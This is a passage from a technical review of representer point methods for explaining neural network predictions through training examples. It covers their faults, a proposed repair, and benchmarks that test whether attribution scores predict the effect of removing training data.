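Representer values are far faster to compute than the influence functions of the time. Yeh and colleagues timed both on 50 random test images from each collection, and the table gives the averages in seconds.

| Dataset | Influence functions, per test image | Fitting the copy, once | Representer values, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267.08 | 7.09 | 0.10 |
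| Animals with Attributes | 172.71 | 12.41 | 0.19 |

At these rates, explaining 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take less than two minutes with representer values and about three days with influence functions. Representer values are faster because they don't require the inverse Hessian. Once the features and weights of the training examples are in memory, explaining a new input takes one pass through the network and $n$ inner products.

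One reviewer gave this efficiency as the main reason for their enthusiasm about the paper. It is still an advantage, but the comparison is out of date. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a later algorithm made influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster, which is about the size of the gap in the table. The two methods also compute different things, since influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, while the representer method calculates that example's share of the output.

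Yeh and colleagues found another problem with influence functions. For over 300 of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, every training example had an influence of exactly zero, so the examples could not be ranked. For roughly 200 more, the largest influence was between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-28}$, small enough for rounding errors to matter. The representer values were larger and more evenly spread.

They traced the zeros to using the loss as the quantity to explain. If a network classifies a test image with near certainty, the loss is almost flat and its slope can round to zero. They reproduced the effect with a small network and two well-separated groups of points in the plane. All the influence values for a test point were zero, while the representer values picked out points of both classes near the boundary.

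These influence functions estimate how much removing a training example would change the test loss, and a value of almost zero may well be correct. If the network is nearly certain of the right class, removing one example will hardly change the loss. Representer values divide a logit into shares, and a logit can be large even when the loss is flat. The influence values in these tests were almost zero because they include the slope of the test loss as a factor, which the influence function of a logit does not. The near-zero values are therefore a good reason to explain logits instead of losses, but a weaker reason to prefer dividing the output into shares over estimating the effect of removing examples.

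## 2021: the same examples for every input, and a proposed repair

Sui and colleagues compared the lists of training examples that the 2018 method returns and found two faults. The top examples change with the penalty strength $\lambda$, and inputs that the network puts in the same class get nearly the same list. In their slides, they call such explanations "unfaithful" to the given network and "class-level". The photographs returned for a bear or a rhino still look plausible when each list is seen alone. Sui and colleagues proposed a different way to derive the values, and the result is very close to an influence function.

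### Lists that change with the penalty

The network was a small ResNet-20 fine-tuned to tell cars from horses in CIFAR-10, and its last layer was refitted with several values of $\lambda$. The table lists, by number, the top three training images for one picture of a car at four of these values.

| $\lambda$ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
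| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

The network being explained is the same in every row, so the differences come only from the copy of its last layer.

A toy model shows how this happens. It has one logit and one feature, and two training examples with feature values 1 and 3. The original network gives both a probability of almost 1 for label 1. An example's weight is then the gap between 1 and the copy's probability, divided by $2\lambda n$. For a test input with feature value 1, the shares are:

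| $\lambda$ | Gap, feature 1 | Gap, feature 3 | Share, feature 1 | Share, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

With the weaker penalty, the example that the copy fits less well ranks first. The stronger penalty makes the copy's predictions for both examples less confident and the gaps more similar, so the example with the larger feature ranks first. As $\lambda$ grows further, both gaps approach 0.5 and the ranking depends only on the features.

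### Lists shared by a whole class

In the toy model, the two examples rank in the same order for any test input with a positive feature, because that feature multiplies both shares. Something similar happened with the ResNet, where four different pictures of cars all had the same top three training images, 1499, 3291 and 3749, in that order. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 changed the top image three times, but at each value it was the same for all four cars.

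The fault also appeared in a film review classifier that used a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. The method gave the same three training reviews as the explanation for four positive test reviews, and another three for two negative ones.

To see why, write the features of a test input as $\mathbf{f}_t = \mu + d_t$, where $\mu$ is the average for its class and $d_t$ is what distinguishes this input. The representer value splits into

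$$\alpha_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t = \alpha_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mu + \alpha_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top d_t.$$

The first term is the same for every input in the class. If it varies much more from one training example to the next than the second term does, it determines the ranking. Suppose a badly fitted training example has a gap of 0.4 and a well fitted one has a gap of 0.01. The well fitted example needs more than forty times the similarity to rank higher. Similarities within a class rarely differ by that much, but gaps do. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the sizes of training gradients can vary by several orders of magnitude. Sui and colleagues reached the same conclusion after plotting each training image's rank against $\alpha_i \mathbf{f}_i$, which does not involve the test image, and finding a strong correlation.

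One possible reason for a small $d_t$ is neural collapse. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), if training continues after the training error reaches zero, the last-layer features of each class converge to their class mean. Complete collapse would give all training inputs of a class identical lists. It would also give all examples of a class the same features and therefore the same weight, so none could rank above the others in its class. In the lists that Sui and colleagues found, some examples rank clearly above the rest, so collapse could not have been complete.

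Real networks usually do not reach exact collapse. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) reports only reduced variation within classes. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured this variation in an image classifier and a language model, on two datasets each, and found no strong evidence of collapse during training of normal length. Training more than three times as long did not reduce the variation to zero.

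Sui and colleagues did not measure collapse. Their ResNet classified every test image correctly and may have been fairly close to collapse. Their text network still misclassified some of its training reviews, so it had not reached the phase in which collapse occurs, yet different inputs shared lists of examples. The fault can therefore occur without collapse, though collapse probably makes it worse.

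### What the sign of a value means

Yeh and colleagues thought their method gave the most insight through inhibitory examples, because these explain why a network does not choose a class. But with ordinary labels and non-negative features, the sign of a value depends only on the training example's label, as the formula for the weights showed. *TREX* (2020), which adapts representer values to ensembles of decision trees, makes this easy to see by writing each contribution as a product of weight, label and similarity.

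Under these conditions, calling a picture of an elephant "inhibitory" for the antelope class means only that its label is not "antelope". Every elephant picture that shares any feature with the input is inhibitory, whatever the input is. The size of the value adds information because it is large for examples that resemble the input and that the model fits badly. This can help someone find ambiguous labels, but it is not evidence that the network learned from the elephant picture to suppress the antelope class.

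With two classes, an example's two weights are equal and opposite, so the list for one class is roughly the reverse of the list for the other. Images 1499, 3291 and 3749, the three most positive for the cars, are among the four most negative for a test image of the other class.

The sign rule has two exceptions. Features that can be negative, as in many recurrent networks, allow negative similarities. And if the last layer is a copy, the original network's probability replaces the label in the weights. For example, if the original network gives a training image a probability of 0.5 for its own label and the copy gives 0.6, the image's weight for that label is negative because the copy's probability is higher. When the original network is nearly certain, the sign still follows the class it predicts.

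### Local Jacobian expansion

Sui and colleagues proposed a repair that avoids the penalty and therefore doesn't need a copy. The Jacobian in its name is the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer. For a model with one logit, let $\theta^\dagger$ be the trained last layer and $L_i'$ the slope of the loss on example $i$ with respect to its logit.

1. Assume that training has brought the last layer close to a stationary point of the loss, so that $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla L_i(\theta^\dagger) \approx 0$.
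2. Take one small step of stochastic gradient ascent, which raises the loss slightly, to a nearby layer $\theta^*$.
3. Approximate the gradient at $\theta^\dagger$ by a first-order expansion around $\theta^*$, where $H$ is the Hessian at $\theta^*$:

$$0 \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L_i(\theta^*) + H(\theta^\dagger - \theta^*).$$

4. Solve for the trained layer:

$$\theta^\dagger \approx \theta^* - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i(\theta^*).$$

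5. Take the inner product with the test features, and divide the part that comes from $\theta^*$ equally among the $n$ examples:

$$\theta^{\dagger\top} \mathbf{f}_t \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{1}{n}\,\theta^{*\top}\mathbf{f}_t - \frac{1}{n}\, L_i'\; \mathbf{f}_i^\top H^{-1} \mathbf{f}_t \right].$$

The left side is the logit of the original network rather than of a copy. The sum correlated with the actual outputs at 0.98 or more for both the ResNet and the text network. The length of the ascent step had little effect. For one car image, the top three images stayed the same for learning rates from 0.0005 to 10.

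The equal division in step 5 can account for almost all of the trained parameter. In the earlier toy model with ten examples, nine with target 1 and one with target 0, but without a penalty, the trained parameter is 0.9 and the Hessian is 2. Suppose the ascent step leads to 0.89, so that each example's equal part is 0.089. Each example with target 1 then gets $0.089 + 0.011 = 0.1$, and the one with target 0 gets $0.089 - 0.089 = 0$. The ten values add up to the trained parameter, 0.9, but 0.89 of this comes from the equal parts and only 0.01 from the parts that differ between examples.

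The ascent step is not even necessary. If we expand around $\theta^\dagger$ itself, the gradients sum to zero and the equal parts add up to the whole logit. Each value is then

$$\frac{\text{logit}}{n} - \text{estimated removal effect on the logit},$$

where the second term is exactly the influence-function estimate for the last layer. In the toy model this gives the odd example $0.09 - 0.09 = 0$ again. The sum is exact only because the estimated removal effects cancel, so its exactness is no evidence that the individual values are right. Any set of numbers that add up to zero would pass the same test.

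### Dividing by a feature vector

To present the result as a representer theorem, Sui and colleagues write each value as $\alpha_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t$, with

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\theta^*}{n\,\mathbf{f}_i} - \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} L_i'.$$

The first term divides by a vector, which in the paper means taking the reciprocal of each entry. Let $\theta^* = (1, 1)$, $\mathbf{f}_i = (1, 2)$ and $\mathbf{f}_t = (2, 1)$, and ignore the factor $1/n$. The term should reproduce $\theta^{*\top}\mathbf{f}_t = 3$. It does so if we multiply feature by feature, since $1 \times 1 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 3$, but then $\alpha_i$ has a separate number for each feature instead of a single weight for the example. If we add up its entries to get a single weight, 1.5, and multiply by the inner product $\mathbf{f}_i^\top\mathbf{f}_t = 4$, the result is 6 instead of 3. The division also fails whenever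 a feature is zero, which is common after a ReLU.

The second term has a similar problem. In the derivation, $H^{-1}$ is between $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_t$, and it can be part of the weight only if $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Tsai and colleagues handle this correctly for influence functions by keeping the slope $L_i'$ as the weight and making $\mathbf{f}_i^\top H^{-1} \mathbf{f}_t$ the similarity.

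These objections apply only to the factored form. The sum in step 5 is valid without that form, and one can rank the training examples directly by the sum's terms.

### Comparison with an influence function

The closest relative of the repaired values is an influence function for the test loss, restricted to the last layer.

| Part of the formula | Local Jacobian expansion | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
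| Slope of the training loss | at the shifted layer $\theta^*$ | at the trained layer $\theta^\dagger$ |
| Similarity | $\mathbf{f}_i^\top H^{-1} \mathbf{f}_t$, with $H$ at $\theta^*$ | the same, with $H$ at $\theta^\dagger$ |
| Part common to all training examples | adds $\theta^{*\top}\mathbf{f}_t / n$ | multiplies by the slope of the test loss |

Adding the same number to every value cannot change their order, and multiplying them all by the same number can at most reverse it. With one logit and a small ascent step, the repaired method and the influence function should therefore rank the training examples almost identically. Their rankings did largely agree on images. For three test images, Sui and colleagues show the four most positive and four most negative training images under each method, and 22 of the 24 images chosen by the repaired method are also on the influence function's lists.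 Over the examples in either method's top five, the median rank correlation was 1 for both the ResNet and the text network.

The median was $-0.14$ for a third model, which predicted credit risk using XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Sui and colleagues attribute the difference to the terms in the last row of the table, but those terms cannot change the order of a list. Pooling two short lists with little overlap tends to produce a negative correlation. This may explain the sign, but it does not explain why the lists overlapped so little.

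The inverse Hessian also changes what a sign can mean. Suppose two features usually occur together, so that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A training example with features $(1, 0)$ and a test input with features $(0.2, 1)$ have an inner product of 0.2, but $\mathbf{f}_i^\top H^{-1} \mathbf{f}_t$ is about $-3.7$. Fitting the training example better without disturbing the others requires raising the model's first parameter and lowering its second, and the test input's score depends mostly on the second. An example can therefore lower the score of its own class. Training image 5424 may be such a case, because for one test image it is among the four most positive examples under the 2018 method and among the four most negative under the other two.

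The repair also made the lists more specific: the top-three lists for the four cars now contained eleven different images instead of three. But the slope $L_i'$ is still a factor in every value, so badly fitted examples still have an advantage. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had already found this problem in influence functions. They collected the top five training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, and the network gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.511.

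To fix this, they divide each influence by the length of $H^{-1}\nabla L_i$, which measures how far the example moves the parameters overall. This raised the number of different images to 26,430 and their average probability to 0.928. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide by the length of the gradient instead. In a last layer with one logit, this cancels the size of the slope, leaving only its sign and the direction of the features. Neither kind of normalised value adds up to the logit, so a user who wants lists specific to each input may have to give up exact shares of the logit.

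The repair also still depends partly on the choice of a penalty. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss. If a last layer separates the training classes perfectly, the unpenalised cross-entropy has no minimum, because scaling up the layer always lowers it further. The Hessian $H$ then becomes nearly singular and its inverse unstable. For cases where convexity fails, Sui and colleagues suggest damping, which adds $\delta$ to the diagonal of $H$. The result is exactly the Hessian of a loss with the added penalty $\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Damping doesn't change the trained network, but the ranking of training examples may depend on $\delta$. Sui and colleagues varied the size of the ascent step but did not report a similar test for damping.

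The Hessian can also take a lot of computation even for the last layer alone, which has about two million parameters if there are 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

### Tests with wrong labels

In their main numerical test, Sui and colleagues repeated the 2018 data-cleaning experiment on three tasks. They flipped 20% of the image and review labels and 30% of the credit data labels, which lowered test accuracy.

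| Task | Model | Accuracy with correct labels | With flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and horses | ResNet-20 | 100% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Bi-LSTM | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Credit risk | XGBoost | 78.5% | 73.4% |

They ranked the training examples by the size of each example's value for itself and retrained after checking each 5% of the data. They did not run the 2018 method on the credit data because it requires refitting with a penalty, which they considered incompatible with tree ensembles.

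The repaired values did slightly better than the other methods. Their largest gain over the 2018 method was on the images, where checking 40% of the training set (4,000 images) found about 60 more wrong labels, or 3% of the total. On the reviews, the gain was about 35 labels, or 1%. Gains this small are hardly a reason to prefer one method over another. The test also does not address either fault, because it uses only each example's value for itself, so a method that returned the same list for every input could still do well.

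In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Sui and colleagues replaced one word in each of several training reviews with a synonym (such as "good" with "great") and used each method to find the top training example for the altered text. In all three published cases, the repaired method and the influence function returned the original review, as one would expect, while the 2018 method returned an unrelated one. This fits the diagnosis, since even a near-perfect match cannot make up for a very small weight. The test is easy, though, and a plain search for the most similar features would probably pass it too.

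Before computing the lists for reviews and credit applicants, Sui and colleagues removed the training examples that the model misclassified, for all methods, because such examples have large gradients. These examples are the most likely to dominate every list. The 2018 method still returned the same reviews again and again, which strengthens the case against it. The repaired method's lists were more varied on these two tasks, but they do not show how well the inverse Hessian handles badly fitted examples, because the worst of them had already been removed.

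## 2020 to 2026: do the values predict what removing an example would do?

People usually look up the training examples behind an output so they can act on them, for example by correcting a label or deleting a photograph. They then need to know the removal effect, which is how much removing an example would change the output. A representer value is an example's share of the output, and it can be 91 times the removal effect even in a model small enough to solve by hand.

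### Ten copies of one point

Take ten training points that all have feature 1 and target 1. The model is $wx$, and fitting minimises the summed squared error plus a small penalty:

$$10(1-w)^2 + 0.1w^2.$$

The minimum is at $w = 10/10.1$, so the prediction at feature 1 is 0.990 and each point has a residual of 0.0099. Because the loss here is a sum rather than an average, the training weight is the residual divided by 0.1, which is 0.099. All the similarities are 1, so each point's share is also 0.099, and the ten shares add up to 0.990.

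With nine points the prediction is $9/9.1$, or 0.989. Removing a point has lowered it by only 0.0011.

When one point is removed, the other nine make up for almost all of its share. The prediction falls slightly, so each remaining residual grows from 0.0099 to 0.0110, and each remaining share grows in proportion, from 0.0990 to 0.1099. The nine increases total 0.0979, which nearly replaces the missing 0.0990. The other points compensate less when the penalty is strong. With a penalty of $10w^2$, the prediction is 0.5, each share is 0.05, and removing one point lowers the prediction by 0.026, about half its share.

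For each number of removed points, the table compares the actual fall in the prediction with two estimates. The influence estimate is the number of points removed times the slope of the prediction with respect to one point's weight in the objective.

| Points removed | Actual fall | Sum of their shares | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.099 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.0097 | 0.495 | 0.0049 |
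| 9 | 0.081 | 0.891 | 0.0088 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0098 |

The influence estimate is good for deleting one point but about a hundred times too small for deleting all ten. The shares give the exact effect of deleting all ten, though each is far too large for a single deletion. If we delete the points one after another, the first deletion lowers the prediction by 0.0011 and the last by 0.909. The average over the ten deletions is 0.099, the same as the share. They match because the points are identical; shares do not generally equal such averages. So 0.0011 is the right number for judging whether one copy matters, and 0.099 is right for dividing the credit for the prediction among ten equal contributors.

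In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) use duplicate training examples to argue against defining an example's influence as the effect of deleting it. The argument is sound, but it does not help someone who has to decide whether to delete an example.

### What the tests measure

Researchers test attribution methods in several ways, and a method can do well in one test and badly in another.

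| Test | Procedure | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Retrain without each example in turn and correlate the changes with the scores | The scores predict single removals |
| Removing the top examples | Delete the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and measure the change | The ranking picks out a group that the output depends on |
| Linear datamodeling score | Retrain on many random subsets and correlate the outputs with summed scores | The scores predict the removal of arbitrary groups |
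| Flipped labels | Give some examples wrong labels and rank all examples by their score for themselves | The scores pick out suspicious examples |
| Identical class or subclass | Check whether the top example is of the same kind as the test input | The explanation looks sensible |

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says that tests such as flipped labels need less computation than the retraining tests but give only a partial picture, because each is limited to one application. Only the first three tests in the table directly concern removal, and much of the early evidence about representer points comes from the other two.

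### Wrong labels in CIFAR-10

Garima and colleagues compared representer points with influence functions and with their own method, TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities at several moments during training. They trained a ResNet-56 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, then changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. These errors are harder to find than random ones because they resemble mistakes a human labeller might make. Training on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

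"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" (2020) compared TracIn, representer points and influence functions at finding mislabelled images, using only the network's last layer for all three. For representer points, it refitted that layer and ranked the images by the size of their training weights. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for each of the other two methods. A random order would have placed about 20% of them there. Correcting the labels found by TracIn also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

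TracIn probably did best partly because it includes earlier moments in training, when the network had not yet memorised the wrong labels. By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. An example that the network fits has a small training weight, whether its label is right or wrong. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because TracIn also did best on handwritten digits, where the network fitted only about 90% of the altered training labels.

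The result is evidence against using representer points to clean data for a network that has memorised its training set. Like the earlier tests with wrong labels, it does not show whether representer values predict the effect of removing an example.

### Explanations of the right class

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) focused on what users will accept. They argued that people will start to distrust a program that justifies the label "cat" by showing a dog, even when the label is correct. They therefore proposed two minimal requirements. One is the identical class test, which requires the top training example to have the class that the model predicts for the test input.

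The identical subclass test is harder. Hanawa and colleagues randomly split each dataset's original classes into two groups, A and B, and trained the model only to tell A from B. To pass, the top example must come from the same original class as the test input, although the model never received those classes as labels. If cats and frogs are both in group A, a frog is the wrong explanation for a cat. According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which uses both tests, choosing at random has a success rate of one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

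The table gives the average success rates over six datasets of images, texts and tables, with logistic regressions and neural networks.

| Similarity measure | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of last-layer features | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
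| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues did not test representer points by name, but they call the representer value similar to the inner product of gradients. The formulas show how close the two are. In a last layer, the gradient for an example is its residual vector times its features, so the inner product of two gradients is

$$\langle r_i, r_t \rangle\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t,$$

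where $r_i$ and $r_t$ are the predicted probabilities minus the labels, with the predicted class serving as the label of the test input. With two classes, each residual vector has the form $(a, -a)$, and $\langle r_i, r_t \rangle$ is $2a_i a_t$. The test input's factor $a_t$ is the same for every training example, so ranking by this inner product gives the same order as ranking by representer values. The subclass test has two classes, so its result should carry over fairly well. The match is not exact for the neural networks, because Hanawa and colleagues used the gradients of all layers.

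The identical class test, by contrast, is a very weak test of representer points. The sign of a representer value usually follows the training example's label, so the top example nearly always has the right class, even when the ranking is otherwise poor.

The scores are low because inner products favor long vectors. An inner product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by both lengths. A training example of length 1 that points in exactly the same direction as the test input therefore scores lower than one of length 20 whose cosine is only 0.1, since 1 × 1 is less than 20 × 0.1. Hanawa and colleagues found that examples with very long gradients were rare, but that ranking by inner product selected almost nothing else, and selected the same ones for inputs of different classes. Sui and colleagues found the same fault in the lists of representer points. Using the cosine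 alone removes the fault because it ignores length.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, object that the most influential example may well belong to another class. A network trained to recognise cats also learns from pictures without cats, and an example near the boundary between two classes can matter more to a prediction than a close match far from it. In a support vector machine, even an exact copy of the test input has no effect if it lies well outside the margin. A low score for influence functions therefore doesn't prove that they estimate removal effects badly.

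High scores are also weak evidence that removing an example would change the output. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods for image generators. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method returned skateboarding scenes. So did programs that compare pictures without using the generator. Those programs did relatively badly when tested by removing the images they had selected, even though most readers would find their lists convincing.

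### Removing the top examples from text classifiers

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran the removal test that a reviewer of the 2018 paper had asked for, though on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, for two tasks: telling positive from negative film reviews (SST), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model, and recorded how much the probability of the originally predicted class changed.

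| Ranking | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Inner product of gradients | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Inner product of features | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
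| Distance between features | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |

Representer points gave the largest fall of the eight methods when 50 film reviews were removed. On MNLI they gave the smallest fall at both sizes, and removing 50 examples produced a change closer to zero than random removal did. The results for random removal vary by about 0.02, and each figure averages only 50 test inputs, so the differences among the better methods deserve little weight.

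On MNLI, removing the top 500 representer points instead of the top 50 had more than a hundred times the effect. On SST, removing the 50 nearest reviews did no more than removing random ones, while removing the nearest 500 lowered the probability by 0.54. This pattern is expected if many training examples are near substitutes for each other, as in the ten-point model. Removing 500 representer points had a clearly larger effect than removing 500 random examples on both tasks, so the method does find groups of examples that affect the prediction. But removing the most similar examples, which can be chosen without any training weights, had at least as large an effect in three of the four columns.

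Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether each method could reveal a known flaw in the training data. Models trained on MNLI tend to conclude that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. They collected test inputs on which the model made this mistake and measured the word overlap in the training examples that each method ranked highest. A good method should return pairs with a high overlap, since the model learned the mistake from them. The average overlap was 0.40 for random examples, 0.43 for the top representer point and 0.35 for the top ten. For the cosine of gradients, it was 0.55 for the top example and 0.56 for the top ten. Someone using representer points to diagnose this mistake would probably have missed its cause.

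### A ground truth that changes with the random seed

All the removal tests assume that retraining gives the correct answer. K and Søgaard checked whether it gives the same answer twice. They trained small image networks with weight decay on two datasets of handwritten characters, to tell 0 from 1 in MNIST (1,000 training examples) and A from B in CoMNIST (about 800). They then changed only the random starting parameters and compared the scores each method gave all the training examples. The table gives the average correlations between two such runs.

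| Scores | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of removal on the test loss | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| TracIn, from saved checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.628 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.955 | 0.963 |

The actual removal effects hardly correlated between runs with different starting parameters, even though within each run the retrained networks started from the same parameters as the network they were compared with. The tenth of the training set with the largest effects in one run overlapped with the corresponding tenth in another by 19% on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing the order of the training data or the batch size instead of the starting parameters gave similar results.

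These tasks probably exaggerate the problem. The networks classified 95% to 100% of the characters correctly, so removing one example in a thousand could barely change the loss, and small random differences in training could easily outweigh its effect. But single removals are hard to measure elsewhere too. *RL-IF* (2026), which traces how agents learn by trial and error, reports a very low signal-to-noise ratio for them and instead removes 4,096 records at a time.

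Representer values were much more stable, but a score can be stable without being informative. A score of 1 for every training example of the predicted class and −1 for all the others would correlate perfectly between runs, and the sign of a representer value follows nearly the same rule. Stable values also did not reliably find planted examples. K and Søgaard added a small mark to some training images of one class and gave them the label of another, so that the network learned to associate the mark with the wrong class. The planted examples should then be the most influential ones for test images with the mark. After averaging over 20 networks, every method passed this test on MNIST, but on CoMNIST representer points failed and only the two versions of TracIn and the cosine of gradients passed.

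K and Søgaard propose averaging scores over many training runs as a general practice. With 20 networks in each average, the correlation between two averages of actual removal effects rose to 0.595 on MNIST but stayed at 0.007 on CoMNIST. For representer values, the correlation was 0.995 on MNIST and 0.943 on CoMNIST. But an averaged value describes the training procedure and no longer divides a particular network's output among the training examples.

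### Predicting the removal of random groups

Because single removals are so noisy, the usual measure is now the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It works as follows:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training set and retrain the model on each.
2. Record the output of each retrained model for one test input.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs, and average it over test inputs.

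A score of 1 means that the sums put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and random scores would give 0. The sums in step 3 assume that removing a group of examples has roughly the same effect as the single removals added together. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, states this assumption openly. The ten-point model shows that the assumption can fail badly for large groups of copies.

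The LDS uses only ranks, so shares that are all 91 times too large would not lower it. Redundancy lowers it when some examples have more copies than others. Suppose three training points have features $(1, 0)$ and target 1, and a fourth has features $(0, 1)$ and target 0.2, with the same loss and penalty as before. For a test input with features $(1, 1)$, each of the three copies has a share of 0.323 and the fourth point has a share of 0.182. Removing a copy lowers the output by only 0.015, but removing the fourth point lowers it by 0.182, so the shares rank the examples in the wrong order. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy also makes attribution less accurate in language models.

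Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether representer points predict the effect of removing training examples. Their benchmark, *dattri*, compares the 2018 method with influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, which combines compressed gradients from several independently trained networks. For single removals, they retrained 5,000 models per setting, each without a different training example. For the LDS, they trained models on random halves of the data.

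With logistic regression on handwritten digits, representer points did better than random on both measures, but worse than most versions of influence functions. With neural networks, they did about as well as random scores on both. No method predicted the effect of single removals for a small network on the same digits, which agrees with K and Søgaard's findings. On a larger image network, a music generator and a text generator, only TRAK had a clearly positive LDS. In the same benchmark, representer points were much better than random at finding wrong labels with logistic regression and somewhat better with the small network. A method can therefore do well at finding wrong labels, the test Yeh and colleagues relied on, without being useful for predicting what retraining would do.

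The difference between logistic regression and networks is to be expected, because removing half the data changes the features a network learns, while a logistic regression's features are fixed.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts the effect of removing examples far more accurately. It multiplies each training example's loss by a weight, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so these weights completely determine the trained network. It then works backward through every step of training to compute the exact slope of a test output with respect to each weight. Adding up the slopes for the removed examples predicts the change in the output. Unlike earlier influence functions, *MAGIC* does not assume that training has reached a minimum, but it does require a training procedure that responds smoothly to small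 changes in the weights, and some standard procedures need adjusting first.

After removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the removed fraction rose towards 20%, as expected for an estimate based on slopes.

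Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured *MAGIC* again with 300 retrained models for each removed fraction.

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Small language model on children's stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The drawback is that each test output needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. Chen and colleagues save time by differentiating combinations of outputs. With 100 passes for 500 test images, their best method had an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the data was missing, about half the score from using all 500 passes. Representer values still require far less computation.

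Neither *MAGIC* nor the 2026 comparison tested representer points. Their scores also can't be compared directly with those in *dattri*, which removed half the training set rather than 1% or 5%. The near-random result in *dattri* is still the best direct evidence on representer points, and it gives no reason to expect them to come close to *MAGIC* in the same test.

### Can a share be right without predicting anything?

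A defender of representer points can reply that these tests miss the purpose of the method, because the sum explains the existing network. Retraining produces a different network, with different features and partly different mistakes, and an explanation of the first need not predict how the second behaves. K and Søgaard's findings give this reply some support, since the effects of removing single examples were not reproducible in their experiments.

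But an interest in one particular network does not by itself favour shares. Ilyas and Engstrom have the same interest, and they distinguish predicting how an average newly trained network would behave from predicting how this specific network would have turned out with different data. Fixing every random choice makes the second prediction well defined, and their results show that it can be made accurately for small removals. Removal effects can therefore still be studied despite the random seed, provided they are measured carefully.

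The reply is also wrong to assume that the shares are facts about the trained network alone. In the ten-point model, $w = 0.990$ and each point has a share of 0.099. A single training point with feature 1 and target 1.089 gives the same $w$ under the same penalty, but its share is 0.990. The two models agree on every input, so the difference between the shares comes entirely from the training data. A share therefore describes how the data produced the model, and it is fair to ask what it implies about the effect of changing the data.

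A point's share does give the exact effect of subtracting that point's term from the last layer's weights $w$ by hand, though few people have any reason to do this. If we subtract one term and leave the other nine as they are, the prediction falls by 0.099, to 0.891. Retraining on fewer copies would not give this model, since even a single copy gives 0.909.

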